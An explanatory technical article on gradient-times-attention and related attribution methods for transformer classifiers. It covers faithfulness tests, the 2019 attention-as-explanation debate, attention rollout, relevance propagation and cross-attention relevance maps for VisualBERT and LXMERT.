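# Gradient-times-attention explanations of transformer classifiers, and the trouble with totals per modality

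## How a transformer classifier combines its inputs, and what an attribution score claims

Gradient-times-attention is a method for explaining single predictions of a transformer, a type of neural network that can handle text, images, sound and mixtures of them. It gives each part of an input a number that stands for how much that part contributed to the predicted class. It is a form of feature attribution, the family of techniques that divide a prediction among the parts of its input. When the input combines text and images, researchers often add up the numbers for each and report a total such as "70% image, 30% text". *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews research from January 2020 to early 2024 on explaining such mixed-input models. It found that attention-based techniques were the most common and that there was little system in how they had been evaluated.

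### From a captioned photograph to a class

An example is a classifier that sorts captioned news photographs into topics. One photograph shows a football pitch with a crowd behind it, and the caption reads "Champion striker arrested". The classifier predicts the topic "sport".

A transformer works on tokens, which are units of input. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is a small square patch or, in many models from around 2019, a region that an object detector picked out. A modality is a kind of input, so the example has two, text and image. The network first turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It also adds a class token (CLS in most papers), which corresponds to no part of the input and gathers information from the other tokens during processing.

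Tokens exchange information through attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it when they introduced the transformer. Learned matrices compute three vectors from each token's current state: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the key length d, and applies a softmax, which makes the results positive and forces them to add up to 1:

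a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

The output is Σ a_j v_j, an average of the tokens' values v_j weighted by the attention weights a_j.

One such calculation is a head. A layer consists of several heads, which run side by side with different matrices, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Residual connections around both parts add each part's output to the token's existing state instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a linear readout converts the final state of the class token into logits, one raw score per class, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. One reason, which *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) mentions, is that the final softmax flattens gradients.

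Transformer classifiers commonly combine modalities either from the first layer or only near the end. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) puts caption tokens and image regions into one sequence and runs it through a single stack of 12 layers with 12 heads each, so any token can attend to any other from the first layer on. A variant in which the image joined only in an extra layer at the very end reached 68.18% accuracy on a visual question-answering benchmark, against 70.80% for the full model. Early mixing improved accuracy there, but it also makes credit harder to assign, because after a few layers the vector at the position of "striker" also carries information about the pitch.

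*ViLBERT* (2019) describes the other design, in which cross-attention joins parallel streams for text and image. In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from one modality and the keys and values come from the other. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) describes both designs with one formula. The table of query-key products has four blocks (text to text, text to image, image to text, image to image). A single-stream model computes all four at once, while a two-stream model computes the within-modality blocks in some layers and the cross-modality blocks in others. The two designs performed equally well when trained under the same conditions.

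The choice still matters for attribution because the softmax runs over different sets of tokens in the two designs. In a single stack, a token's attention weights add up to 1 across words and image regions together. In a cross-attention layer, a word's weights add up to 1 across image tokens alone, even if the image is irrelevant to the class. Attention totals per modality are therefore not comparable between the two designs.

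### The score for one head

A gradient is a rate of change. If raising one attention weight by 0.01 raises the logit for "sport" by 0.03, with everything else held fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight is 3.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a network small enough to make the meaning of the score exact. It has one attention layer and a linear readout from the class token. With a single head and a readout vector w, the logit is

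y = w·(Σ a_j v_j) = Σ a_j s_j, where s_j = w·v_j

The number s_j is token j's value projected onto the class: it says how far that token would push the logit if it received all the attention. Holding the values and the other weights fixed, ∂y/∂a_j = s_j. The gradient-times-attention score is then

a_j × ∂y/∂a_j = a_j s_j

and the scores of all tokens add up to y. Researchers call this adding-up property completeness. Invented numbers for the news photograph show it at work:

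| Token | Attention weight a_j | Projected value s_j | Score a_j s_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| class token | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "Champion" | 0.10 | +4 | +0.4 |
| "striker" | 0.20 | +3 | +0.6 |
| "arrested" | 0.30 | −2 | −0.6 |
| pitch | 0.25 | +4 | +1.0 |
| crowd | 0.10 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.5 |

The word "arrested" has the largest attention weight but lowers the logit for "sport". Attention weights alone cannot show this because they are never negative. *Contribution Weights* (2026) makes the same point geometrically: an attention weight gives only the strength of selection, and a token's signed contribution also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a review in which average attention ranked the word "popular" first, but all the gradient-based methods they tried disagreed, as did LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to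 the predictions for copies of the text with words randomly removed.

### Why the sum does not survive in a real classifier

The derivation changed one attention weight and left the others alone, which the softmax never allows. Suppose someone deletes "arrested" from the caption. The remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again, and the logit becomes (1.5 + 0.6) / 0.7 = 3.0. The deletion raises the logit by 1.5, although the score of the word was only −0.6. In general, deleting token j from this small model lowers the logit by

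a_j (s_j − y) / (1 − a_j)

so the effect depends on whether the token's projected value lies above or below the current average y. The crowd has a positive score of 0.1, but its projected value of 1 is below 1.5, and deleting it pushes the logit up slightly, to about 1.56. Even with one layer, then, the sign of the score and the sign of the removal effect can differ.

The same difference appears in the theorem that Lopardo and colleagues prove about the gradient with respect to a token's input vector. One term is proportional to the attention weight and includes the value and readout matrices, as in the simple score. Another term, proportional to a_j (s_j − y), appears because changing a token also changes its key and therefore the distribution of attention. This term is zero only if the token's projected value equals the average or the query and key matrices cancel.

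Scores from different layers cannot simply be added together. If a second layer with weights b_k sits on top of the first, then y = Σ_k b_k Σ_j a_kj s_j. Even if all the weights were independent of one another, each layer's scores would add up to y, and the two layers' scores together would add up to 2y. Any method that builds one relevance map from all layers therefore needs a rule for combining them. Residual connections add a part r that bypasses attention, so the logit is r + Σ_j a_j s_j and the scores leave out r. It is also unclear what a weight in a late layer refers to. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the vectors on which attention acts may already have mixed in information from other inputs.

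A transformer also has nonlinear parts, such as the feed-forward networks. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives the exact output of a linear model, but only an approximation, sometimes a bad one, for a nonlinear model. Suppose a later layer caps the logit at 1, and either the pitch or the word "striker" alone would be enough to reach the cap. When both are present, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients and both scores are zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on these two inputs. This is the saturation problem, and it arises when the modalities are redundant, meaning that either alone would support the same class.

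Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, corrects the sum by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input (such as a blank image) to the real one. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) explains that the scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs, and that saturation is less of a problem. However, someone must choose the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all-zero vectors, the average input, random training examples and blurred images among the common choices, and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

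Attribution scores that add up to the logit are not necessarily correct. A method that assigned the whole logit to the crowd would also satisfy completeness.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and removal tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Evaluations often treat the two as the same. A map that highlights the pitch would look sensible to anyone who knows football, even if the classifier had relied on a photographer's watermark. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it. They therefore want tests of faithfulness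 to exclude human opinion. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation is an approximation and a counterexample to any method is easy to find.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with a removal test. They delete, mask or replace part of the input, run the classifier again and record the change in the logit or probability. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the prediction a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should roughly preserve it (sufficiency). For images, deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in order of their scores and measure the area under the resulting curve of the classifier's output. Removing the same amount of input at random is a useful control. Removal tests are attractive because they compare the scores with the classifier's actual behaviour, without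 requiring anyone to judge what it should have done.

The main weakness is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. A caption with missing words or a photograph with grey squares can lower the probability of "sport" because the input is strange, even if the missing piece never mattered. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) examined this using Gemma language models as classifiers. Erasing important words, swapping them for neutral placeholder tokens or blocking attention to them frequently produced inputs that were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned model, while replacements written by a separate editing model stayed in distribution.

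The choice of filler can also change which explanation scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted pixels. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), replacing deleted words with a padding token favours methods that pick words far in meaning from that token.

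Tests that remove words work poorly for some classes. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) observes that removing words one at a time from an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic, so a test based on when the predicted class flips gives the worst possible score to any explanation of such a comment, good or bad. Inputs with missing pieces can also be unlike the training data. Retraining the model on such inputs can address this, but the test then evaluates a different model from the one in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that retraining cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from a dataset in which the remaining tokens repeat the same information.

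A model can also give the expected output in a removal test for the wrong reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that insertion and deletion do not check whether the model reaches its prediction for an altered image through the same internal computation as for the original, and reports that black images with no content can produce high confidence. Removal tests still have value, but a result is more convincing when it holds under several kinds of replacement.

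### Three claims behind one table of scores

People draw three separate conclusions from scores like those for the news photograph. The first is a ranking within a modality, such as that the pitch mattered more than the crowd. The second is an input's polarity, meaning whether it raises or lowers the score of the predicted class, as when "arrested" counts against "sport". The third is how much each modality contributed to the prediction.

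Claims about the scores' ranking by strength, their signs, and the split between image and text each need their own evidence. Taking absolute values of all scores preserves their ranking by strength but removes their signs. Multiplying every image score by ten preserves every sign and the ranking within each modality but changes the split. A test that removes only image regions therefore cannot validate a claim about how much the image contributes relative to the text. The split also depends on whether the scores are summed with their signs or as absolute values. In the small example, the image supplies 1.1 of a signed total of 1.5, or 73%, but 1.1 of an absolute total of 2.7, or 41%.

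The split may also have no single right answer. Suppose a logit is 1 when a certain image and a certain caption occur together and 0 otherwise, which is a pure interaction. Removing either modality destroys the whole prediction, so the two removal effects add up to 200%. If the modalities are fully redundant, removing either one changes nothing, and the effects add up to zero. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, and both cases violate that assumption.

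## Text classifiers in 2019: which attention weights change the decision when removed

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and recorded when the predicted class changed. They ordered the weights by size, by gradient, by the product of the two (the gradient-times-attention score), and at random, so their experiment was an early removal test of that score. Several groups disagreed that year about whether attention weights explain predictions.

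The classifiers in that dispute were simpler than transformers. An encoder turned each word into a vector, an attention layer averaged the vectors, and a final layer assigned a class. The encoder was usually a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the text word by word from both ends and carries information along, so each word's vector can reflect the entire text.

### Setting weights to zero

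Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and reviews by rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five each for Amazon and Yelp. The average length ranged from 73 words for Amazon to 395 for IMDB. For each of the four collections they trained six models, 24 in all, by combining two layouts with three encoder options. The hierarchical layout has one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. The flat layout has a single attention layer over all the words. The encoder options were a recurrent network, a convolutional network that mixes each word only with its close neighbours, and no encoder.

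Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the last attention layer, which weights sentences in the hierarchical models and words in the flat ones. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1 and ran the model's final layer again. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

The encoder did not run again after the removal, so any information it had already copied from a removed word into the vectors of other words stayed. The test therefore measures how much the vectors entering the attention layer matter, and is only weak evidence of how much the original words matter. Serrano and Smith chose it as the lowest standard that attention could be expected to meet.

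### Removing one weight

For each text, one 2019 study removed the item with the largest attention weight, then separately removed a random other item, and compared the effects on the output probabilities. Removing the top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, and even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two removals had almost the same effect in many cases.

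They also counted decision flips, meaning changes in the predicted class. In the hierarchical recurrent model for Yahoo Answers, only the top sentence's removal flipped the decision in 8.7% of texts, only the random sentence's removal did in 1.3%, both removals did in 0.5%, and neither did in 89.6%. Flips were probably rare partly because the texts are redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any of them is enough to classify it.

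The test was repeated with the top item of the other rankings. In all 24 models, removing the item with the largest product of gradient and attention flipped more decisions than removing the item with the largest attention weight. Removing the item with the largest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing attention's top item in 14 of the 24. An item can have a very large gradient but an attention weight so small that removing it changes nothing.

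### Removing weights until the class changes

In their main experiment, Serrano and Smith removed items in order from the top of each ranking until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, few removals should be enough. They took the gradient of the predicted class's probability and removed the items with the largest positive values first. They left out texts with only one item and texts whose class never changed, even after every item was removed.

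Removing weights in order of attention often did better than removing them in random order, but in many of the models with encoders it did much worse than ordering by the gradient or by the product of gradient and attention. In 10 of those 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

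A small calculation shows why the product does well here. Take a classifier with two classes and a linear final layer, and ignore constant terms. Let m_j be the lead that the predicted class would have over the other class if item j received all the attention. The actual lead is Σ a_j m_j, and after the removal of a set R it becomes

Σ_{j not in R} a_j m_j / (1 − Σ_{j in R} a_j)

The denominator is positive, so the class changes exactly when the numerator falls below zero, and the quickest way to get there is to remove the largest a_j m_j first. The gradient of the predicted class's probability is proportional to m_j, which makes this the order of the product. Invented numbers for a review of four sentences illustrate it:

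| Sentence | Attention a_j | Lead m_j | Product a_j m_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | +3 | +0.90 |
| C | 0.23 | −3 | −0.69 |
| D | 0.02 | +5 | +0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.31 |

Removing weights in order of attention flips the decision after two removals, A and then B. Removing them in order of gradient also takes two removals, starting with D, which has almost no attention weight. Removing them in order of the product of gradient and attention flips the decision after only B is removed.

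With two classes, the product finds the smallest possible set of weights whose removal changes the decision. With five or ten classes it loses this guarantee, because the gradient compares the predicted class with all the others at once, while the change depends on only one other class. Serrano and Smith therefore treated none of their rankings as a gold standard. Their test also intervenes just before a linear layer, where the product comes close to computing what the test measures. The product is not guaranteed to do as well in a deep transformer, which has many nonlinear parts.

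The decision often flipped late under every ranking. The flat recurrent models computed attention over hundreds of words in many texts, and a large fraction of the words often had to be removed. In several comparisons the median fraction was at or near 100%. The decision flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without one, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and the product was still often the most efficient ranking. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many positions. If every vector carries about the same lead m_j, the product ranking is the same as the attention ranking, and no order of removal flips the decision until almost nothing remains.

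Decision flips are also a coarse measure. In a two-class problem, a removal that lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 counts the same as one that leaves it unchanged. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method which directly measures changes in probability may lose its advantage when the test counts only changes in the predicted class.

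### Different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had independently taken a different approach to the question. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), mostly with a recurrent encoder.

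To test the first expectation, they compared the ranking by attention with the ranking by input gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent models and between 0.48 and 0.84 for an encoder that processes each word separately. In the recurrent models, attention agreed similarly weakly with leave-one-out scores, which record the change in output when one word is missing, with τ between 0.05 and 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

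This is evidence that the rankings disagree, but it does not establish which one is right. Jain and Wallace declined to treat gradients as ground truth and acknowledged that the many irrelevant words in a long text may lower τ. They did not test the product of attention and gradient.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the encoded vectors fixed. In a negative film review, the original model attended strongly to the word "waste", but an alternative set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. An optimiser then searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The weights it found often differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. Positive cases in a task of detecting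 diabetes from hospital discharge summaries were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

The experiment shows that the final layer would have given the same answer for many distributions of attention over the same vectors. This is unsurprising if the vectors are nearly identical, since changing the weights then barely changes their weighted average. The result casts doubt on heat maps of attention weights that single out one word as responsible. The reply concentrated on a separate question, whether a trained model could itself have produced those alternative weights.

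### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights cannot be set independently of the rest of the model, because the model computes them with parameters learned together with the encoder and the final layer. Weights that an optimiser finds for one text therefore do not come from any model. The optimiser also has a lot of freedom, since for an average IMDB review it can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter further held that attention may offer an explanation even if it is not the only one.

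They proposed four tests, which they ran on recurrent models with two classes:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every position the same weight. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can hardly settle whether attention explains anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
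- **Repeated training.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film reviews but varied considerably for the negative diabetes cases, where a large difference from the original weights is therefore less remarkable.
- **Attention as a guide.** They gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On IMDB this network reached an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights.
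- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently, with one set of parameters for all texts.

The adversary's results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On all four remaining datasets, its attention could differ substantially from the original model's with similar predictions and little loss in F1 score. The differences were less extreme than in the text-by-text search, except on the short film reviews, where attention could change with almost no effect on the predictions. But the simple network mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On IMDB it scored 0.700 with them, well below its score with equal weights, although on one medical dataset it did as well with them as with the original weights.

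I find the guide test the most informative part of the reply, but weights that help another network may not be faithful to the original one. They can highlight words that generally help with a task even if the recurrent model relied on other evidence.

Later work narrowed the claim about alternatives further. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the trained-adversary method to question answering and natural language inference, where the method failed to produce different attention distributions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternatives were generally harder to find for a recurrent model trained to tie the vector at each position more closely to the word there.

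### The case for attribution to the input

Bastings and Filippova questioned the purpose of the debate. Most of these studies wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods, such as gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, are designed for this and cover the computation from the words to the prediction, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Convenience is a weak defence of attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also found it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients directly.

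The argument also applies to gradient-times-attention, though less strongly. Its gradient covers the path from the attention weight to the output, which the weight alone does not, but it leaves out the path from the input words to the attention layer. Bastings and Filippova did not show that input attribution does better in removal tests, and they endorsed no particular method. They noted that some input attribution methods are unreliable and that a list of scores per word can never fully explain a deep nonlinear model. They left room for research on what attention does inside a model. Text classification may also be a poor task for studying this, because random attention weights barely affect its accuracy, while equal weights substantially damage machine translation.

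### Later tests on transformers

Most of the 2019 models were recurrent or convolutional networks with a single attention layer. Their results are a reason to test attention scores in transformers, but they are not evidence about how those scores behave across many heads and layers.

A partial bridge comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. They repeated the comparison on five datasets and included BERT, a widely used text transformer, as one of the encoders. They deleted words from the input itself, so the encoder ran again without them. These are their averages for models with ordinary attention:

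| Encoder | Flips after deleting the top token: attention / gradient / product | Share of tokens deleted before a flip: attention / gradient / product |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% / 5.2% / 5.7% | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 6.2% / 6.5% / 8.3% | 0.56 / 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% / 10.1% / 13.9% | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.27 |
| Each word separately | 8.0% / 9.8% / 13.7% | 0.41 / 0.21 / 0.17 |

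The product is best or joint best in every row, but on BERT its advantage almost disappears. About half of the text must be removed before the decision changes, and what remains looks little like ordinary writing. The attention weights also come from a single layer that Chrysostomou and Aletras added on top of BERT, so these results don't test BERT's own attention heads.

Their results also give a rough check of the advice to use input attribution. Averaged over the same BERT models, gradient-times-input needed 0.73 of the tokens and integrated gradients 0.55, both worse than the product's 0.52. Ranking words by the effect of omitting each one needed only about 0.44, but it requires an extra run of the model for every word.

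*Reading Why* (2026) reports single-word deletions for small text transformers, including one with ordinary softmax attention and one with a different attention rule. In the softmax model, deleting the word ranked highest by attention times gradient flipped 40% of decisions, or 72% of those that any single-word deletion could flip. Deleting the top word by gradient times input flipped only 14%. In two other models, gradient times input did better, flipping 43% of decisions in both, while attention times gradient flipped 38% and 33%. The better ranking therefore varied even among small transformers given the same kind of test.

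## VisualBERT and LXMERT: relevance maps for text and images

The 2019 experiments scored a single attention layer just below the final readout. VisualBERT's 12 layers of 12 heads produce 144 tables of attention weights for every captioned photograph, and no single table links the class token to all the original words and image regions. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, merge these tables into a relevance map, a table scoring how much each input token matters to each output token. Their rule multiplies attention by its gradient within each layer and carries the scores from one layer to the next. It also covers cross-attention, for which they knew of no earlier method. Kibria and colleagues note that cross-attention remains hard to interpret, and that researchers have still not thoroughly examined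 residual connections, which carry much of a transformer's information.

### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced the idea of following attention through the layers. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. In the upper layers, the class token's attention was almost uniform. By that depth the vectors at all positions may carry similar information, so a heat map of the last layer shows very little.

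Their method, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention weights over the heads to get a matrix W. It then gives half the weight to the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual connection, through which a token keeps its own state:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer L down to the first:

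rollout = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

Matrix multiplication sums the contributions of all paths from an output token to an input token. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, so a path with weights 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2.

To test this, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention and 0.71 for rollout through all six layers, but attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69. They used input gradients for comparison in a compact version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow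 through the network. It did about as well or somewhat better, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it gives the same map for every class and can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, adds that rollout assumes information flows linearly and ignores the nonlinear parts of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the tokens' states change. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution and suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradients.

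### Relevance propagation and the 2020 method

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication through the layers but replaced the attention weights with scores for a chosen class. The matrix for one layer is

I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R_A)⁺

Here A holds one head's attention weights, ∇A holds the gradients of the class score with respect to those weights, and R_A holds the weights' relevance. The symbol ⊙ multiplies entries in the same position, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero.

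The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and works backwards. At each step it divides the relevance R_i of a unit among the units j that feed into it, in proportion to their values x_j times the connecting weights w_ji:

R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki) R_i

The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. Transformers cause two difficulties. A residual connection might add −99 to a state of 100, which gives 1, and proportional division then assigns relevances of 100 and −99 to the two parts. These still add up to 1, but such large numbers make the calculation unstable. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, and each factor receives the full relevance, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevances in both cases so that the two parts' totals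 add up to the relevance available and neither is negative.

### The 2021 rule for one modality or a single stream

The 2021 method leaves out LRP and uses the attention weight itself. For each layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it.
2. Set negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads.
4. Update the relevance map with the result.

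The first three steps give the matrix

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The relevance map R starts as the identity matrix, because each token contains only itself before the first layer. The update is then

R ← R + Ā R

The term R represents the residual connection, and the product Ā R adds the relevance that the attended tokens had already accumulated. After the last layer, the row of R for the class token holds one score per input token. Because VisualBERT is a single-stream model, this row contains the scores for both modalities. The method is easier to apply than its predecessor because it needs access only to the attention modules, while LRP requires a special version of every layer.

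Setting negative scores to zero affects all later totals. In the earlier news photograph example, the word "arrested" had a score of −0.6 for the class "sport" and now gets 0. The remaining scores add up to 2.1, although the logit is 1.5. The image's share is now 1.1 of 2.1, or 52%, compared with 73% using signed scores and 41% using absolute values.

Chefer and colleagues criticised rollout for mixing positive and negative contributions, which makes them build up when they should cancel. Zeroing the negative contributions removes them but doesn't let them cancel the positive ones. If one head gives a token +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the average is 0 with signs and 0.2 after zeroing. Keeping the signs would cause a different problem in the update rule. The gradient in every layer is taken with respect to the final class score, so a path through two negative scores would have a positive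 product and look like support.

The resulting map never contains a negative score, so a user looking for evidence against a class has to compute a second map for a rival class. The 2020 method's maps of film reviews did differ by class. For example, BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the maps showed these two pieces supporting opposite classes. Such differences are still weak evidence about whether an input counts for or against a class, and later tests checked directly whether inputs with positive scores raise the class score.

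### A two-layer example

Suppose the input consists of a class token, one word and one image patch. In the first layer, the class token's row of Ā is (0, 0.2, 0.1), in the order class token, word, patch. The word's row is (0, 0, 0.4), so the word's representation includes information from the patch. In the second layer, the class token's row is (0, 0.5, 0). All other rows are zero.

After the first layer, the word's row is (0, 1, 0.4), with 1 for the word itself and 0.4 for the patch. In the second layer, the update adds 0.5 times this row, or (0, 0.5, 0.2), to the class token's row.

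| Class token's row of R | Class token | Word | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last layer alone gives the patch zero relevance, so a heat map of that layer would suggest that the classifier ignored the image. In the full map the patch has 0.3, with 0.1 coming directly in the first layer and 0.2 through the word. Adding the class token's rows from both layers without multiplying would give the patch 0.1, which is one eighth of the total for word and patch instead of 30%.

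Such percentages depend on the scale of the classifier's logits. Every entry of Ā contains a gradient, so a path through two layers contains two gradients. Doubling all the logits leaves the order of the classes unchanged but doubles every entry of Ā. The direct part of the patch's score then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while the part that passes through the word quadruples from 0.2 to 0.8. The word's score doubles to 1.4. The patch's share rises from 30% to 42% (1.0 of 2.4), although the classifier attends to the same things and predicts the same class. The word still ranks above the patch in this example, but the method doesn't specify which scale to use when computing the shares.

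### Integrated gradients over attention weights

The gradient in Ā describes small changes around the actual attention weights, so the 2021 method still has the saturation problem. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, had already combined attention with integrated gradients. They scale all the attention weights of one layer from zero up to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

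Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

F is the model's output as a function of that layer's attention weights, and α is the scaling factor. In practice they averaged the gradient over 20 steps.

In the earlier saturation example, a later layer capped the logit at 1, and the pitch and the word "striker" both scored zero. If each would contribute exactly 1 without the cap, the logit rises along the path from zero until α reaches one half and then stays flat. Each token therefore gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the correct total of 1.

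Hao and colleagues tested their scores by removing attention heads from BERT. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer drastically reduced accuracy, while keeping only two per layer preserved strong performance. They also compared their scores with an existing measure that multiplies attention by the gradient of the training loss, which is close to gradient-times-attention. On a natural language inference dataset, with only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% when the heads were selected by their scores and about 40% when they were selected by the existing measure. The gap may not be due to the integration alone, because Hao and colleagues, unlike the existing measure, also used the largest single score in each head and the probability of the correct class. The experiment also ranks heads rather than input tokens.

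Their method scores each pair of tokens in each layer, and a separate procedure selects the largest scores to draw a tree from the words up to the class token. It does not multiply layers to produce a relevance map. The reference input, attention weights of zero, is also unusual because the weights in a real transformer must add up to 1. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that other heads and residual connections usually remain active at this reference point. The output there is not a consistent neutral value, which can shift the scores and make them hard to compare across inputs or parts of the model.

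### Cross-attention in LXMERT

LXMERT processes text and image in two streams and joins them by cross-attention, so the 2021 method keeps four relevance maps. R_tt and R_ti record how much text tokens draw on text and on the image, and R_ii and R_it record how much image tokens draw on the image and on text. The maps within a modality start as identity matrices. The maps between modalities start at zero, because no information has passed between the streams yet.

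A self-attention layer in the text stream updates two maps:

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_tt

R_ti ← R_ti + Ā R_ti

The second update is needed because text tokens may already contain image information from an earlier cross-attention layer, which they pass on when they attend to one another.

In a cross-attention layer, where text tokens supply the queries and image tokens the keys and values, the rules are

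R_ti ← R_ti + N_ttᵀ Ā N_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it

The last rule covers text information that had moved into the image tokens and now returns to the text. The image stream has the same rules with text and image swapped.

N_tt and N_ii are row-normalised versions of R_tt and R_ii. To compute N_ii, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity from R_ii, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity back. If an image token has accumulated scores of 0.03 and 0.01, they become 0.75 and 0.25. Each row of N_ii then sums to 2, with 1 from the identity, which represents the token itself, and 1 from the accumulated scores. Chefer and colleagues explain that the gradients make the accumulated scores small, so the identity would dominate without normalisation, and they wanted the two parts to count equally.

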